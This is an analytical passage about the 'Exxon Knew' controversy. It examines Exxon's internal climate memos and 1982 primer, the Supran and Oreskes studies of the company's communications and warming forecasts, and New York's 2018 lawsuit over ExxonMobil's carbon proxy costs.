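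The main witnesses spoke under their own names. Garvey also appeared on camera, and Werthamer supplied photographs from the ship. But in its account of the reporting, the site does not say who provided which papers or describe any terms for providing them. Copies of a forecast that Shaw helped write in December 1980, Roger Cohen's letter of September 1982 and the 1982 primer all carry a dated stamp with the name of Harold Weinberg, a research manager, so they probably came from his office files. The stamp doesn't show who kept them afterwards or who gave them to a reporter.

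InsideClimate News published the main documents in full. It posted the primer in 2015 as *Exxon CO2 Primer (1982)*, and ExxonMobil later put a copy on its own website. In December 2020, Justin Anderson, a lawyer for ExxonMobil, attached the site's copies of several papers to a sworn statement defending the company. ExxonMobil disputed the papers' meaning but not their authenticity.

### James Black's briefing

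Black spoke to the Management Committee in July 1977 from slides, with no script. The text people quote comes from an updated talk he gave to another company group on 18 May 1978. He dictated that version soon afterwards for colleagues who had missed the first talk. Nobody can therefore be sure which of its sentences Exxon's chairman heard.

Black (1978), in *The Greenhouse Effect*, put atmospheric carbon dioxide at about 330 parts per million and estimated that fossil fuels had already raised it by 10% to 15%. If fossil fuel use grew by 2% a year until 2025 and then declined, the concentration would peak in about 2075 at twice its normal level. That growth rate was close to what Exxon's planners expected. The best available model predicted that a doubling would warm most of the earth by 2°C to 3°C and the poles by two or three times as much.

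Black took all of this from recent publications and conversations with leading researchers, not from discoveries by Exxon, and he listed his references. He also spent a good deal of the talk on the doubts. Several biologists thought that clearing forests had released as much carbon dioxide as burning fossil fuels, or more, and the models represented clouds and oceans crudely. But he noted that better knowledge might make the predictions worse.

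The most quoted line in the paper is that mankind had "a time window of five to ten years" before hard decisions about energy might become critical. InsideClimate News overstated this by presenting it as Black's estimate that "quick action was needed". Black took the window from a workshop in Austria in February 1978, so it was almost certainly not in the 1977 briefing. The workshop's energy group had concluded that the world could take five to ten years to find out how serious the problem was. The group thought it was too early to limit fossil fuels, but also that nobody should encourage using them.

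The article also misquotes Black as writing that some countries "would" have their agricultural output reduced or destroyed, when he wrote "could". A later retrospective, Inside Climate News' *The Impact of 'Exxon Knew' Smoking-Gun Documents Endures*, says Black briefed the board of directors in 1978. These errors are small, but they all make the warning sound firmer or more official than it was.

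### The tanker study, 1979 to 1982

Exxon budgeted more than $1 million over three years for the tanker project, about 0.1 percent of its research arm's annual spending. Garvey oversaw the installation of the instruments in Aruba in August 1979. The project was meant to measure how fast the oceans were absorbing carbon dioxide, because fast absorption would give the oil industry more time.

ExxonMobil's spokesman, Richard Keil, told the reporters in 2015 that the project was about the marine carbon cycle and "had nothing to do with CO2 emissions". It was about the marine carbon cycle, but Shaw's letters from the time contradict the claim about emissions. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business* quotes them at length. In December 1978 Shaw justified the project by "our need to assess the possible impact of the greenhouse effect on Exxon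 business". In November 1979 he called for "a very aggressive defensive program" in climate research because legislation affecting the company was likely.

Exxon's defensive motive did not make the science bad. Takahashi said he and his Columbia colleague Wallace Broecker refused to take part unless they could publish whatever they found, and Exxon agreed. Werthamer recalled that the company wanted a study clean enough to win it a place in the debate. "It was for the company not to be the bad guy," he said in Inside Climate News' *N. Richard Werthamer*.

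The letters also show that the subject reached senior executives. In November 1979, Edward David, president of Exxon Research and Engineering, wrote to George Piercy, a senior vice president of Exxon, that the results could affect how the company viewed coal and synthetic fuels compared with nuclear and solar energy. In June 1980, Weinberg reported that Piercy had "questioned him closely" about how carbon dioxide moves between the air and the sea.

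Exxon cancelled the project in 1982. InsideClimate News attributes this to the loss of expected federal money, while Garvey's statement to Congress mentions it together with the layoffs that followed the fall in the oil market. Either way, the cancellation doesn't look like suppression, since Garvey, Shaw and their colleagues had published a paper on their method, and Takahashi used the ship's data in studies that came out in 1990 and 2009.

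### Roger Cohen's memos

By 1981 some of the company's researchers were arguing about how alarming their message to senior executives should be. Morey O'Loughlin, another senior vice president, had asked whether Exxon's forecasts of fossil fuel use to 2030 were realistic, given the greenhouse effect and acid rain. Werner Glass, a scientist, drafted a reply for David to sign, writing that the changes by 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic". Glass admitted that he had based the draft on no calculations, only on what he thought he had heard his colleagues say.

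Cohen thought this might be "too reassuring". In a memo of 18 August he told Glass it was "distinctly possible" that the warming after 2030 would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the earth's population, because the climate would still be responding to gases already in the air. InsideClimate News presents the two men as disagreeing, and they did disagree about the later decades, but *Affidavit of Justin Anderson* points out that Cohen's memo gives "well short of catastrophic" as the best guess for the effects observable in 2030 itself.

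Cohen's letter of 2 September 1982 went to the science office at Exxon's New York headquarters. Its best-known sentence reports the scientific consensus on warming, but most of the letter is about a challenge to that consensus.

Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had argued that extra heat at the equator mostly evaporates water instead of raising the temperature. If so, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide might warm the planet by less than 1°C. An oil company had good reason to hope that Newell was right. Cohen's group put the mechanism into a simple climate model and found that it reduced warming in the tropics, but extra warming in the polar regions offset this, so the global average stayed within the consensus range.

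Cohen also wrote that the consensus was "not unanimous" and that no clear warming would be visible until about 2000. He reported that participants in a meeting on 24 August had discussed the risk of the press exaggerating the results but still wanted the research to continue, partly because it would give Exxon the credentials to speak with authority. In 1982 the company's interests and Cohen's "ethical responsibility" both favored publishing, so we can't tell from the letter which mattered more to his superiors.

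### The 1982 primer

On 12 November 1982, Marvin Glaser, an environmental affairs manager at Exxon Research and Engineering, sent 15 colleagues a primer on the greenhouse effect. The primer consists of a short summary and a technical review that the subsidiary's planning division had finished in April.

The planners started from Exxon's long-range energy forecast, in which the world's use of fossil fuels more than doubled between 1979 and 2050 and coal supplied just over half of the total by the end. They worked out how much carbon each fuel would release and assumed that 53.5% of it would stay in the air. For the temperature, they assumed that doubling the 1979 concentration of 337 ppm would add 3°C. Their figures fit the standard rule that every doubling adds the same amount of warming:

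warming since 1979 = 3°C × log₂(concentration ÷ 337)

For 2050 they expected 516 ppm, which is 0.61 of a doubling and gives 1.8°C.

| Year | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Warming since 1979 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 355 | 0.2 |
| 2000 | 374 | 0.5 |
| 2015 | 409 | 0.8 |
| 2030 | 450 | 1.3 |
| 2050 | 516 | 1.8 |
| 2080 | 640 | 2.8 |
| 2090 | 688 | 3.1 |

Researchers at Harvard later judged most of Exxon's warming projections accurate, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023).

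The summary, which is the part a busy manager would have read, gives a lower "best estimate" of 1.3°C to 3.1°C of warming if the current carbon dioxide concentration doubled. The planners based this range on when warming would first stand out from natural variation, which they reckoned would take about 0.5°C. They tried two dates for this, 1979 and 2000. They also tried two figures for the carbon dioxide concentration before the Industrial Revolution, 265 and 295 ppm, because nobody was sure of it.

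If a rise in carbon dioxide from 295 to 337 ppm had produced half a degree of warming by 1979, the climate was sensitive, and 674 ppm would bring 3.1°C. If the concentration had started at 265 ppm and the half degree took until 2000 to appear, 674 ppm would bring only 1.3°C.

This method has a serious weakness because the oceans delay warming, and a climate that has changed little so far may still change a lot. The planners wrote that the temperature would probably lag the carbon dioxide by about 20 years, but they left the lag out of the calculation.

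The planners' range also isn't directly comparable with Cohen's, because he counted the warming from one doubling of the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level, while they counted all the warming from pre-industrial times up to 674 ppm, which is more than one doubling. Converted to a single doubling, their figures come to roughly 1.0°C to 2.6°C, against Cohen's 1.5°C to 4.5°C. They acknowledged in the technical review, but not in the summary, that their range was "considerably lower" than the generally accepted one. Glaser was on the copy list for Cohen's letter, so he should have known the consensus figure ten weeks before he sent the primer out.

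The primer contains strong evidence for both sides of the later argument. The planners wrote that preventing the warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". They wrote that melting Antarctic ice could raise the sea by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington, and that some scientists were concerned the effects might be irreversible once they were measurable. They also wrote that there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" and that serious problems were unlikely before the late 21st century. They concluded that changing the world's energy use then would be "premature in view of the severe impact such moves could have" on economies and societies.

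InsideClimate News's first article quoted the warnings but left out that conclusion. It also joined the line about cutting fossil fuels to one about "potentially catastrophic events" with the words "Unless that happened". In the primer the two lines are pages apart, and the second introduces the passage on Antarctic ice, which the planners expected to take centuries to melt. Within a week, the reporters did quote the word "premature" in their third article, *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*. Neither article mentions that the primer's best estimate was below the consensus.

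The full primer complicates the story that Exxon changed course in 1989. In 1982, the company's planners were already advising against cutting fossil fuels until the science was clearer, much as Duane LeVine later advised the board. Exxon's public description of the science changed more than this advice did.

The primer was also less secret than the articles suggest. Glaser (1982), in *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*, told recipients not to distribute it outside the company but allowed them to use it as a basis for discussing the issue with outsiders. The 15 listed recipients include David, Cohen, Weinberg and LeVine, then a research director. LeVine was therefore sent the 1982 science seven years before he briefed the directors. The list does not include Piercy, O'Loughlin or the chairman, Clifton Garvin. Glaser wrote that the material had gone widely to Exxon's management, but the list doesn't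 show how far up it went or who read it.

### The people who could not or would not talk

Banerjee told Daley that the age of the story was the biggest difficulty. The events were almost 40 years old, and many of the people she wanted to interview had died or had dementia. The reporters had to rely on Black's and Shaw's papers, colleagues and children. Black's daughter remembered his belief that "big science could save the world", which helps explain him but doesn't show what the Management Committee told him.

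A fair number of others refused to comment. The most important were probably Cohen and Brian Flannery, the modeller who stayed on and became the company's chief scientist. Both had helped to confirm the consensus in the early 1980s and later disputed it in public. Cohen had explained his change of mind in a 2008 essay. While still at Exxon, he wrote, he was "well convinced" by the case made by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and found it "flimsy" only when he looked more closely. The IPCC published its first report in 1990. If Cohen remembered correctly, he still accepted the science after Exxon had begun to stress doubt about it, so his change of mind can't explain the company's.

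Some people who talked to reporters later regretted it. Ken Croasdale, a retired Arctic engineer, complained that Sara Jerving of the Columbia team never told him her real subject. He wrote that if she had, he "might have refused seeing her or at least attached some conditions", according to emails released by House Oversight Democrats. Dan Masterson, another engineer, wrote that he would have ended the interview if she had pressed him on global warming.

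This is Croasdale's recollection. Steve Coll found that Jerving had identified herself as a journalist, but that doesn't establish how fully she described the project. She might well have lost both interviews if she had described it fully. A lawyer taking a deposition doesn't face that risk, because the witness has to attend.

The witnesses who did talk to InsideClimate News were also poorly placed to explain why Exxon changed course. Werthamer left Exxon in 1983, so he was speaking as an outsider when he said that its executives later became "climate deniers". Morrel Cohen stayed until 1996, but he worked in the laboratory. Banerjee told WNYC Studios that she could only "surmise" what had happened. Her explanation was that new managers such as Lee Raymond had wanted Exxon to stick to oil, and that many of the climate researchers had already gone. This is plausible, but it is based on who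 was in charge at the time, not on a witness or a memo.

She acknowledged to Daley in 2016 that other reporters and watchdog groups had already documented Exxon's campaign against emission limits, and that her team had not found out who decided on it.

*Exxon and Climate Change*, published on the free-market economics site Econlib, argues that the reporters never found a document in which Exxon decided to mislead people, only papers by "different employees with different beliefs at different times". That describes the 2015 papers fairly, and the later term "smoking-gun" overstates what they show. But the criticism underrates how consistent the scientists were. Black, Shaw and Cohen disagreed about timing and severity, but all three told their superiors that the problem was worth taking seriously.

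A paper closer to the decision surfaced later. Frank Sprow, then head of corporate research, wrote it in the months after James Hansen's 1988 testimony and said Exxon had adopted it as policy, according to *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change*.

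## Counting and scoring the documents

Reporters quote the most striking lines they find, which can misrepresent a company's files as a whole. InsideClimate News had checked with climate scientists of the period and concluded that Exxon's caution was normal until 1986. But that check relied on the scientists' memories from about three decades earlier and covered only the years before Exxon changed its public position. It also couldn't show how typical the quoted memos were.

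ExxonMobil pressed that last point in 2015, saying the allegations rested on "deliberately cherry-picked statements". It posted internal documents on its website, along with a ten-page list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles that its scientists had published since 1983. It argued that the list undercut the charge that it had hidden its research. It told the public, "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind."

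### The 187 documents

Supran and Oreskes, two researchers in Harvard's history of science department, took up that challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They used content analysis, which codes each document in a defined set by fixed rules and counts the results. Their set included internal documents, peer-reviewed papers, other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and 36 advertorials from The New York Times, which are paid advertisements written in the style of newspaper opinion pieces.

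InsideClimate News had supplied 28 of the 32 internal documents. ExxonMobil could have addressed the charge of selective quotation by releasing files that supported a different account, but only three or four of the 22 documents it had posted were not already in the reporters' collection.

Supran and Oreskes read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each document, and as much of the rest as they needed. They marked every passage in which the writer accepted or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people, then gave the document an overall code. One of them coded every document. To check the coding, both separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents and agreed on the overall code 89% of the time.

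Doubt was often reasonable in the early years, so they excused doubts that the earth was warming in documents dated up to 1990, and doubts that people were the cause in documents dated up to 1995, the years in which the IPCC first reached each conclusion. Exxon's 1982 primer, for example, said there was no clear evidence of warming yet, but they still counted it as accepting human-caused warming.

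| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Doubted it unreasonably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | at most 1 (5%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 1 (2%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 21 (81%) |

The percentages are shares of the documents that took a position. Most of the rest took mixed positions or expressed only doubts excused under the filter.

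The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the filter. Without it, 18 internal documents in the paper's count express a position on human-caused warming, of which 3 accept it outright, 4 doubt it and 11 do both. Exxon's staff mostly told each other that warming was likely but that much about it was uncertain, a less dramatic message than the 80% suggests. The contrast with the advertorials remains even without the filter, since 14 of the 18 internal documents (78%) contain at least some acceptance, against 5 of the 26 advertorials (19%).

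The study's evidence is weaker on whether the company thought warming would be serious. Of the 17 internal documents that discussed this, 6 accepted that it would be and 8 were mixed, while 13 of 21 advertorials expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes call the differences between the four kinds of document significant, but according to their own test, chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in nine (p = 0.11). Most researchers use a threshold of one in twenty.

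They also found that 64% of the advertorials, 9% of the internal documents and 3% of the peer-reviewed papers expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. This category included any claim that cutting emissions might cost more than it was worth, which is a policy argument that a person can make while accepting all the science.

The coding is coarse for both doubt and acceptance. In one 1997 advertorial, Mobil said that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play" in warming. In another, it referred to "a high degree of uncertainty over the timing and magnitude" of the effects. Both count as doubting human-caused warming, although the second was a fair description of the science in 1997. A paper counts as accepting human-caused warming even if it only assumes it, as in a study of how to make the oceans absorb more carbon dioxide.

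The papers also come from a narrow group. Haroon Kheshgi, who joined Exxon's research arm in 1986, co-authored 52 of the 72. The file containing ExxonMobil's list of publications has the hidden title "Haroon's CV". The 83% therefore largely reflects the work of Kheshgi and collaborators.

Still, the study responds well to the company's defence that it published its research. Supran and Oreskes agree that it did, and in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) they call the denial of suppression a "straw man" because they had never accused the company of suppressing anything. They objected that it told different audiences different things. Other authors had cited the typical peer-reviewed paper 21 times, which suggests a readership in the tens or hundreds. The advertorials cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars and could reach millions of people.

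At least one advertorial also misused data. ExxonMobil's "Unsettled Science", published in 2000, included a chart of past sea temperatures by Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. The data came from the Sargasso Sea, a part of the Atlantic, and Keigwin called the company's use of them "very misleading" because they did not represent the planet. This is stronger evidence than a code assigned to a document, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of tone.

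### The objections and the larger count

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study. She was a good choice because Supran and Oreskes had cited her textbook on content analysis. She states at the start of her paper that the company paid her, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*.

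Neuendorf's best point was that coders ideally shouldn't know what the researchers hope to find. Here the researchers had done the coding themselves, and Oreskes had already tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* lists her other objections, including that Supran and Oreskes had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company and that counting documents can't show what the public came to believe.

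Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, responded mainly that ExxonMobil had paid for the review and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Both facts are good reasons to check Neuendorf's argument, but they don't answer it. Supran and Oreskes had a better reply, that the company had not challenged their findings about any of the 187 documents. They had published the quotations behind their codes, so ExxonMobil could have paid someone to recode the documents without telling them the purpose. Until someone does that, the criticism only shows how bias could have affected the coding.

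The company also responded in the journal that had published the study. In *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development, objected mainly that Supran and Oreskes had looked at less than 3% of the advertorials, in a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked", as Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports, and, like Neuendorf, that they had used Mobil's advertisements against Exxon.

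The low percentage is misleading, because most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate. But the complaint about Greenpeace was worth testing, and Supran and Oreskes did so in an addendum to their study. They searched the newspaper's archive for advertisements that named either company and used words such as "climate", "carbon" or "Kyoto". With the original 36, this gave them 1,448 advertisements. Eight assistants and one of the authors removed the irrelevant ones, and Supran and Oreskes coded the remaining 267.

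For 1989 to 2004, the period of the original study, they now had 39 advertorials that took a position on human-caused warming. Of these, 28 (72%) expressed doubt and 8 (21%) accepted it. They say this reinforces their finding, but it does so only partly. The fuller search makes the result harder to dismiss as an accident of sampling, but the share expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%. Subtracting the old totals from the new ones suggests that about 7 of the 13 additional advertorials expressed doubt and 5 accepted the science. Greenpeace's collection exaggerated the doubt, though most of the advertorials in the larger set still expressed it.

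Swarup's second objection is stronger. Nearly all the internal documents came from Exxon, but the advertorials from before the 1999 merger were Mobil's, and one company's memos can't show that another company misled anybody. Supran and Oreskes attributed each advertorial correctly in their citations. But their 2017 account described Exxon's 1988 plan to emphasise uncertainty and then the first climate advertorial "they" ran in 1989, as if the same people were responsible for both.

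The addendum largely fixes this problem. ExxonMobil, the merged company, ran 16 advertorials between 2000 and 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, and 12 of them expressed doubt. ExxonMobil can't blame those 12 on Mobil. Exxon had also expressed doubt under its own name before the merger. In a 1996 publication, it said the campaign to cut fossil fuel use rested on an "unproven theory".

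Mobil had its own sources of knowledge. In a 1983 status report, its staff wrote that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide might warm the world by 3°F to 6°F (1.7°C to 3.3°C). They noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but also wrote that governments might restrict fossil fuels. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition that is better evidence against Mobil than anything in Exxon's files. The primer says that contrarian theories "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of warming. Mobil ran most of the advertorials that the study counts as doubt for that decade, including nine in 1997, two years after the primer.

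### Scoring the forecasts

Anyone can check a temperature forecast against later measurements, which leaves less room for disagreement than judging the tone of a memo. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes did this for every forecast they could find in 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, and published the results in *Science* in January 2023 as *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. A document qualified only if it gave both the future temperatures and the greenhouse gas levels used to project them.

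The 16 projections came from 12 documents. Seven were internal documents dated from 1977 to 1985, and five were peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections and taken the other four from outside research.

The researchers turned each graph into numbers and compared it with the average of five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2019 or the last year of the projection. The company's scientists had forecast an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues had already done the same for 18 academic and government models published between 1970 and 2007, and found an average of 0.19°C, give or take 0.03°C.

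They then asked whether each projection matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 did, or 63%. Of the six that missed, four had forecast too little warming. If each graph counts once, however many scenarios it contains, 10 of 12 passed, or 83%. The paper therefore reports that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The test is rather blunt, because a forecast with wide error bars passes more easily than one with none.

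A forecaster can also get the temperature wrong simply by misjudging how much fuel people will burn. To allow for this, the researchers made a second comparison using radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. They worked out how much warming each forecast implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

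The 3.7 is the forcing that a doubling produces. On this measure, 12 of the 16 projections (75%) agreed with the observations.

The skill score measures how much better a forecast did than a lazy guess that the temperature would never change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of guessing no change)

Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist had forecast 0.15°C. The forecast was off by 0.05°C and a guess of no warming would have been off by 0.20°C, so the forecast's skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast less accurate than the guess of no warming scores below zero.

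| Forecast | Skill, temperature over time | Skill, temperature against forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 company projections | 67% | 67% |
| Average of the 12 from its own models | 72% | 75% |
| Average of 18 academic and government models | 69% | 69% |
| James Hansen's three scenarios, 1988 | 38% to 66% | 28% to 81% |
| Hoffert and Flannery's central scenario, 1985 | 99% | 89% |
| Exxon's primer, 1982 | 82% | 37% |
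| James Black's briefing, 1977 | −22% | −49% |

The published table lists Black's first score as 22, but it must be minus 22 to fit the range beside it and the stated average. The briefing that opens the "Exxon Knew" story therefore contained the worst forecast in the set. Black showed Exxon's top executives more than twice the warming that later occurred. If they had dismissed his warning as too alarming, they would have been partly right about the numbers.

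The primer's two scores reflect mistakes that partly cancelled out. Its planners left out the delay caused by the oceans, so they predicted too much warming for a given amount of forcing. They still came close on temperature, probably because they counted only carbon dioxide and total forcing grew faster than they expected.

A guess of no change is easy to beat, especially for a forecast made in 2003, after decades of warming. But the academic models were scored against the same baseline, so comparing them with the company's is fair. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because company scientists had developed the models behind 11 of their 12 projections with academic co-authors. Two of the company's 16 projections are also among Hausfather's 18, though removing them hardly changes the averages. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government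 scientists did. That seems right, and the main reason is that Exxon's researchers were working with those scientists.

Some of the paper's other claims go too far, including that company scientists "did not particularly emphasize uncertainty" in their briefings to management. Its evidence is that their projections varied about as much as the academic ones, but that spread shows how far the forecasts differed, not how cautiously anyone presented them. The memos better fit Supran and Oreskes's earlier description in their 2017 study, which said that the company's scientists and managers "tended to focus on the prevailing uncertainties".

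The paper also credits the company with estimating the carbon budget, which is how much more carbon people can burn while keeping warming below 2°C. The estimates run from 251 to 716 billion tonnes for 2015 to 2100, against a modern range of 442 to 651 billion. Kheshgi and a co-author published explicit carbon budgets in 2003. But for the 1982 primer, Supran and Oreskes calculated the budget themselves from a table of emissions and temperatures. The planners had the data to calculate it, but it is a stretch to fault Exxon for not disclosing a number in 1982 that its staff may never have worked out.

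The paper also wrongly calls Lee Raymond the chief executive of Mobil in 1997, when he was running Exxon. The error doesn't affect the scores, but it is unlucky because ExxonMobil had accused the researchers of mixing up the two companies.

Other critics have focused on the researchers. Cowboy State Daily's *Professor Says Flawed ‘Exxon Knew’ Study Designed To Make Money Off Litigation* (2023) notes that Supran has called himself "both a scientist and an activist" and that Oreskes is a paid consultant to a law firm suing oil companies. The researchers' paper acknowledges that both had advised on some of the lawsuits. These ties matter when judging whether a sentence is misleading, but much less for the skill scores, which anyone can recalculate from published graphs and public temperature records.

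### Were the doubts reasonable?

The energy writers Robert Bradley and Richard Fulmer make the sceptical case on Econlib. They point to the disagreements inside Exxon and argue that the company's position was moderate and reasonable for its time. Their best evidence is an internal document from 1981, whose author wrote that nobody had yet proved that rising carbon dioxide was "a serious problem that requires immediate action".

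The counts support them for the early 1980s, when most of the internal documents that took a position expressed both acceptance and doubt. So do the company's estimates of when warming would stand out from the climate's natural ups and downs. Supran and colleagues found such estimates in ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, with a middle value of the year 2000. A company whose scientists expected no clear signal for another 15 or 20 years could honestly say in 1982 that there wasn't one yet.

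Bradley and Fulmer's further claim that global cooling was the largest climate concern of the time is weak. A review that Supran and colleagues cite found that only about 14% of the scientific papers published between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling. In his 1977 briefing, Black showed Exxon's executives a graph in which carbon dioxide made the earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

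Their second post, also on Econlib, defends the company's public doubts about climate models, which The Economist was still calling "crude" in 2019. The skill scores are a good answer for global average temperature, but not for clouds, rainfall or particular regions. They also rely on hindsight, since nobody in 1990 could know that Hoffert and Flannery's forecast would score 99% and Black's minus 22%. Whether an executive was entitled to doubt the models depends on what scientists could justify at the time.

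By that standard, the defence weakens year by year. In 1995 the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate, five years before the middle of Exxon's own estimates. In 2001 it reported stronger evidence that human activities had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and Kheshgi, the company's leading climate scientist, co-wrote the summary. Yet in 2002 Raymond told an oil industry conference that the company did not believe science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. In a 2004 advertorial, ExxonMobil said that "scientific uncertainties continue to limit our ability" to determine the human role in recent climate change. The company's doubts in 1982 had come from its scientists, but by 2004 it was contradicting the report Kheshgi had worked on.

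Bradley and Fulmer have a stronger argument about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit emissions. They say the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.05 degrees by 2050, at great cost. If that was the company's real objection, it could have accepted the science and opposed the treaty. The company did argue about cost in many advertorials, but it often argued about the science as well.

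### What a count can't reach

Supran and Oreskes conclude that ExxonMobil "misled the public". There is good evidence for this in the sense that the company gave readers a worse picture of the science than its own researchers had, and the evidence is strongest for the years after 2000. Neither study can establish that the company deceived readers on purpose, because a code or a skill score doesn't show who approved an advertorial, whether that person had read the research, or what the person believed.

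The internal documents are also from the wrong years to compare with Exxon's public expressions of doubt. All but two date from before the IPCC's first report in 1990, while most of the advertorials that expressed doubt ran from 1997 onwards. The latest of the seven internal documents with forecasts is from 1985. The studies therefore compare what Exxon's staff wrote to each other in one period with what the company told the public in another, and only the published papers cover both periods.

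The 32 internal documents are also not a random sample of the company's files. Former employees happened to keep some of them, reporters found others, and ExxonMobil added a few. The statistical tests in the two Supran and Oreskes papers can show that differences within this set are unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether the unreleased files contain many more frank memos or many more sceptical ones. Supran and Oreskes have invited ExxonMobil to publish a complete archive of its advertorials, which would establish what it told newspaper readers. The drafts, approvals and emails behind those advertorials would be much better evidence of intent, but the company has no reason to publish them voluntarily.

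## The New York investigation and the 2019 trial

On 4 November 2015, seven weeks after InsideClimate News began its series, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, sent ExxonMobil a subpoena for its internal drafts and emails. According to InsideClimate News' *New York Attorney General Subpoenas Exxon on Climate Research*, his office had already been looking into the company for a year, and a person familiar with the work said the articles had made the issue "more ripe".

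### What the state asked for

Schneiderman relied chiefly on the Martin Act, a 1921 New York law against fraud in the sale of shares and bonds. The act gives the attorney general broad power to demand records before filing a lawsuit. The public couldn't read Schneiderman's subpoena to ExxonMobil until the company's lawyers filed it in court almost a year later, as Hulac reported in *Original subpoena finally surfaces in Exxon case* (2016).

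Schneiderman's subpoena contained eleven demands. He requested records of research into the causes and effects of climate change from January 1977 onwards, the year of James Black's first briefing. But he requested papers presented to the board, advertising plans, exchanges with trade associations and records of funding for outside groups only from 2005 onwards. He therefore did not explicitly request the board's papers from the late 1980s, which might have answered Banerjee's remaining question.

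ExxonMobil had to swear which of the state's demands had turned up nothing, and to explain what had happened to any relevant document it no longer had, which is information no archive can offer. ExxonMobil had produced about 1.4 million pages by December 2016, according to Goldberg (2016), an assistant attorney general in Massachusetts, which had opened a similar investigation.

### From old research to recent accounts

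By August 2016, Schneiderman had become less interested in most of what the reporters had found than in whether the company was overstating the value of oil that future climate rules might force it to leave in the ground. He told The New York Times that "the older stuff really is just important to establish knowledge and the framework", in an interview that Gulf News republished as *Exxon Mobil fraud inquiry said to focus more on future*.

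The staffing changed too. Lawyers from the Environmental Protection Bureau had signed the 2015 subpoena, but lawyers from the Investor Protection Bureau signed the August 2016 subpoena to ExxonMobil's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. A month later, Fortune (2016) reported that Schneiderman was asking why ExxonMobil, alone among the major producers, had not written down its assets after oil prices fell by more than 60%.

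The Martin Act probably pushed him in this direction. To win under it, the state needed a misleading statement that was connected with the company's securities and recent enough to sue over. A 1982 laboratory memo could reveal what Exxon's scientists knew, but Exxon had never shown it to investors.

In August 2018 ExxonMobil's lawyers told a judge that the state should "put up or shut up", according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG ‘Puts Up,’ Sues Exxon Over Climate Change Disclosures* (2018). Barbara Underwood, by then attorney general, sued the company on 24 October. The section headings of her complaint cover carbon costs, oil reserves, asset values and the company's analysis of a world that limits warming to 2°C, but they do not mention the research of the 1970s and 1980s.

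### Two prices for a ton of carbon

The main charge concerned what ExxonMobil calls a proxy cost, an assumed price on each ton of carbon dioxide that stands in for climate rules governments may adopt. A company that plans for a high price is less likely to build projects that later rules make unprofitable. Shareholders had been pressing ExxonMobil about this risk, and in March 2014 it published two reports on the subject in return for their withdrawing two resolutions.

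In the New York Attorney General's *Complaint* (2018), Underwood alleged that the company planned with lower carbon prices than the ones it gave investors. Its public proxy cost for developed countries was $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Until June 2014, its internal planning guide reached only $40 in 2030 and did not extend to 2040. Some planners used even less. For a 2014 investment at the company's refinery in Antwerp, they held the price at $40 after 2030 and applied it to only 35.6% of the project's emissions. In the oil sands of Alberta, Canada, planners used the province's existing charges, which averaged less than $5 a ton over all emissions, and assumed these would stay the same for decades.

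Suppose a project will emit one million tons of carbon dioxide in 2040. The bill for that year depends on which method the planners use:

| Method | Price per ton | Share of emissions charged | Cost in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy cost | $80 | 100% | $80 million |
| Internal guide before June 2014, held flat | $40 | 100% | $40 million |
| Antwerp model | $40 | 35.6% | $14.24 million |
| Alberta oil sands | under $5, averaged over all emissions | 100% | under $5 million |

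An investor who applied the public figure to the project's own emissions would expect emissions costs more than five times as high as the Antwerp method gives. Underwood put the gap at more than $25 billion across fourteen Alberta projects. At Cold Lake, another site in the province, the company's planners had calculated that using the public figure would shorten the field's life by 28 years.

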